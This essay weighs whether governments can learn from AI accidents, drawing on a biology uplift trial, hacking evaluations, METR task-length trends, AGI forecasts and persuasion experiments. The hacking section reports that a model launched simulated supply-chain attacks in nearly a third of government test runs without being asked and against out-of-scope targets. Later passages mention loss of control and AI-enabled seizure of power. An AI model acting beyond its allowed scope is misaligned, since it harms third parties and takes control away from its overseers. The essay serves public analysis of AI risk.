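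Nobody knows how quickly the danger from AI really doubles, or whether it grows that steadily. But there is some evidence about how much damage early accidents could do and how fast AI is improving.

### How bad could an early accident be?

An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a first accident that might be too large to learn from. One barrier to creating one is the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots lower that barrier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus that is common in research.

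Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

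This result is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With only nine successes, it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for far more successes, and calculated afterwards that a study of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also hints that AI helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of them kept cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have made no difference.

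The models are also out of date, since most came out before July 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. On the other hand, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attack: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. The trial is therefore decent evidence that chatbots did not give amateurs the skills of a virologist in the summer of 2025, but it does not show whether they could now.

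Evidence about hacking is more recent and less comforting. In May 2026, AISI reported that models were improving at its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend had suggested. It later tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, before release and without the filters that block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, did this in 6.3% of runs. The tests were simulated, so these rates may not hold in real networks.

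People have already carried out large supply-chain attacks, so we know roughly how much damage one can do. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program spread around the world, stopped the computers of the shipping company Maersk and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The victims rebuilt their systems, and other companies improved their defences. If an AI system caused a similar accident, people could learn from that too. An attack that shut down electricity across a continent for months would be much harder to recover from, and none of these tests measured how likely such an attack is.

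### How fast are models improving?

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a frontier model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can do had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time from AISI and Anthropic are close to four months. If a government took a year to respond to an accident, models could by then do tasks about 3 times as long at the seven-month pace, 8 times at the four-month pace, and 17 times at the 89-day pace.

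These figures have become harder to measure just as they have become more important. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. It also has too few long tasks to measure the best models and considers any result above 16 hours unreliable, so it reported Claude Mythos Preview's result only as "at least 16 hours". Experienced forecasters have also struggled to keep up. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction made in mid-January of how long these tasks would be by the end of the year, which already looked much too low by early March.

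A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. A hospital has little use for a system that fails half the time, but a criminal can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one will work.

Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than the technology has advanced. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, it would take until 2031 for half of all firms to be using AI. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with harms that depend on how many businesses use AI, such as unfair hiring.

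In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to step in in time. They had seen no examples of this in high-stakes work, and they call the speed of adoption a key measure to track. The Census figures support them so far, but the average firm may be the wrong one to watch, because AI developers have adopted their own models far more quickly than other businesses have. The accidents of 2026 happened on the computers of two developers and a government institute.

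### How much time is left?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reports that the median panellist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI system would have to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

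People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects much faster change. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group predicted that within 2 to 10 years AI systems would start to improve themselves in a loop. This would eventually produce models capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

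The two forecasts are about different events. AI systems could start to improve themselves well before they met FRI's definition of AGI, and neither forecast gives a date for a catastrophe. But the forecasts imply very different amounts of time to learn from accidents. If the FRI panel is right, governments probably have time to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one. If the AI Futures Project is right at the early end of its range, self-improvement could begin before the EU's rules on hiring software apply in December 2027.

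FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat before 2050, but it does not show that a self-improvement loop is close. A government cannot wait to find out which forecast is right, because if a safety law takes three years to pass, work on it has to begin three years before it is needed.

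### Testing the normal-technology predictions

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could help decide between these views. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI has largely caught up with the best human forecasters. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about 50 questions on world events. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system built by the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Scott Alexander, reports that forecasters on the site then gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. An AI system won it on 5 September, and others finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July,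 an analysis by FRI had already suggested that the best AI systems matched superforecasters on FRI's own set of questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, disputes the FRI result in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that some questions were too easy to answer from existing data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas its clients ask about new crises for which there is little data. It also suspects that some AI systems may mostly be combining betting market prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this argument, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, is also cautious. It compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and does not conclude from them that AI systems necessarily forecast as well as people.

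The prediction has held so far, because AI has matched human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind particularly teams of people using simple software. On a set of Metaculus questions about events between January and May 2026, a team of ten professionals still beat the best AI systems. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle it. If AI stops improving at about the level of the best people, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If it keeps improving beyond that, he thinks we should expect the same in other skills.

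*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disagrees with Alexander on both points. It argues that elections and sports matches are so chaotic that even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly better than a simple rule, and that forecasting is therefore a poor test of whether AI is a normal technology. This objection is fair, because a machine that cannot predict a coin toss might still be much better than any person at finding software flaws.

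Good forecasts from AI systems could reduce the need to learn from accidents if officials could use them to estimate how many lives a proposed rule would save. But that requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts think the systems have improved but still trail the top superforecasters.

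### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The team also estimated the individual effects of 275 human persuaders from the first two experiments, and none was as large as the AI systems' average effect.

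In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21p.

This does not quite disprove the prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. A £1 donation is even weaker evidence of dangerous persuasion. The lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide describe something closer to what the two meant, but the cases cannot show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a trained person, and no ethical experiment could test that directly.

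However, speed mattered a great deal in these experiments, which weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that machines are much faster than people but that speed does not matter for most tasks. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Speed seems to have helped because it let AI make more factual claims. False claims persuaded participants about as much as true ones, and participants had little idea which were which.

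When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They no longer detected an effect from human persuaders, or any effect on donations. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. But people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has measured the effect of hundreds of conversations.

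Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to these results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had explained that human ability is not fixed, because better tools, including AI, improve people's performance too. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasting prediction, but it works less well for persuasion, because the coached debaters still lost to the AI after practising against it and seeing what it would have written in their place.

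Their prediction that businesses would adopt AI slowly has been more accurate, at least according to the Census figures. Overall, they seem to have predicted how organisations would behave better than they predicted the limits of the technology, and learning from accidents depends on both.

### Which harms can people learn from?

Learning from accidents works for most harms from ordinary AI products. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer can change the model within days. The harm is serious, but it does not prevent anyone from correcting the fault. The same is true of most fraud and of an agent that deletes a company's files.

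Other harms are survivable but hard to notice, such as unfair rejections by hiring software or a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. Regulators who wait for an accident may wait for decades, as they did with cars. Regulators need to look for these harms, through audits of hiring software or long-term studies of young users.

Cyber-attacks fall in between. People have recovered from every one so far, and software makers can often send out a fix quickly. But models are improving at hacking faster than legislatures pass laws, so governments would need agencies that can act within weeks, as the stock market regulator did in 2010.

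Learning from accidents would work badly for an engineered pandemic, because the first one could kill millions before anyone worked out what had gone wrong. Losing control of an AI system, or a company using AI to seize power, might be worse in one respect, because either could remove the people and institutions that would otherwise correct the mistake. If these dangers are real, governments have to deal with them before one happens at full scale.

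Society can still learn about catastrophes from smaller failures of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such catastrophes are likely, are building an early warning system to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform a field. But a warning is useful only if people respond to it well enough, and two security alarms at OpenAI did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.
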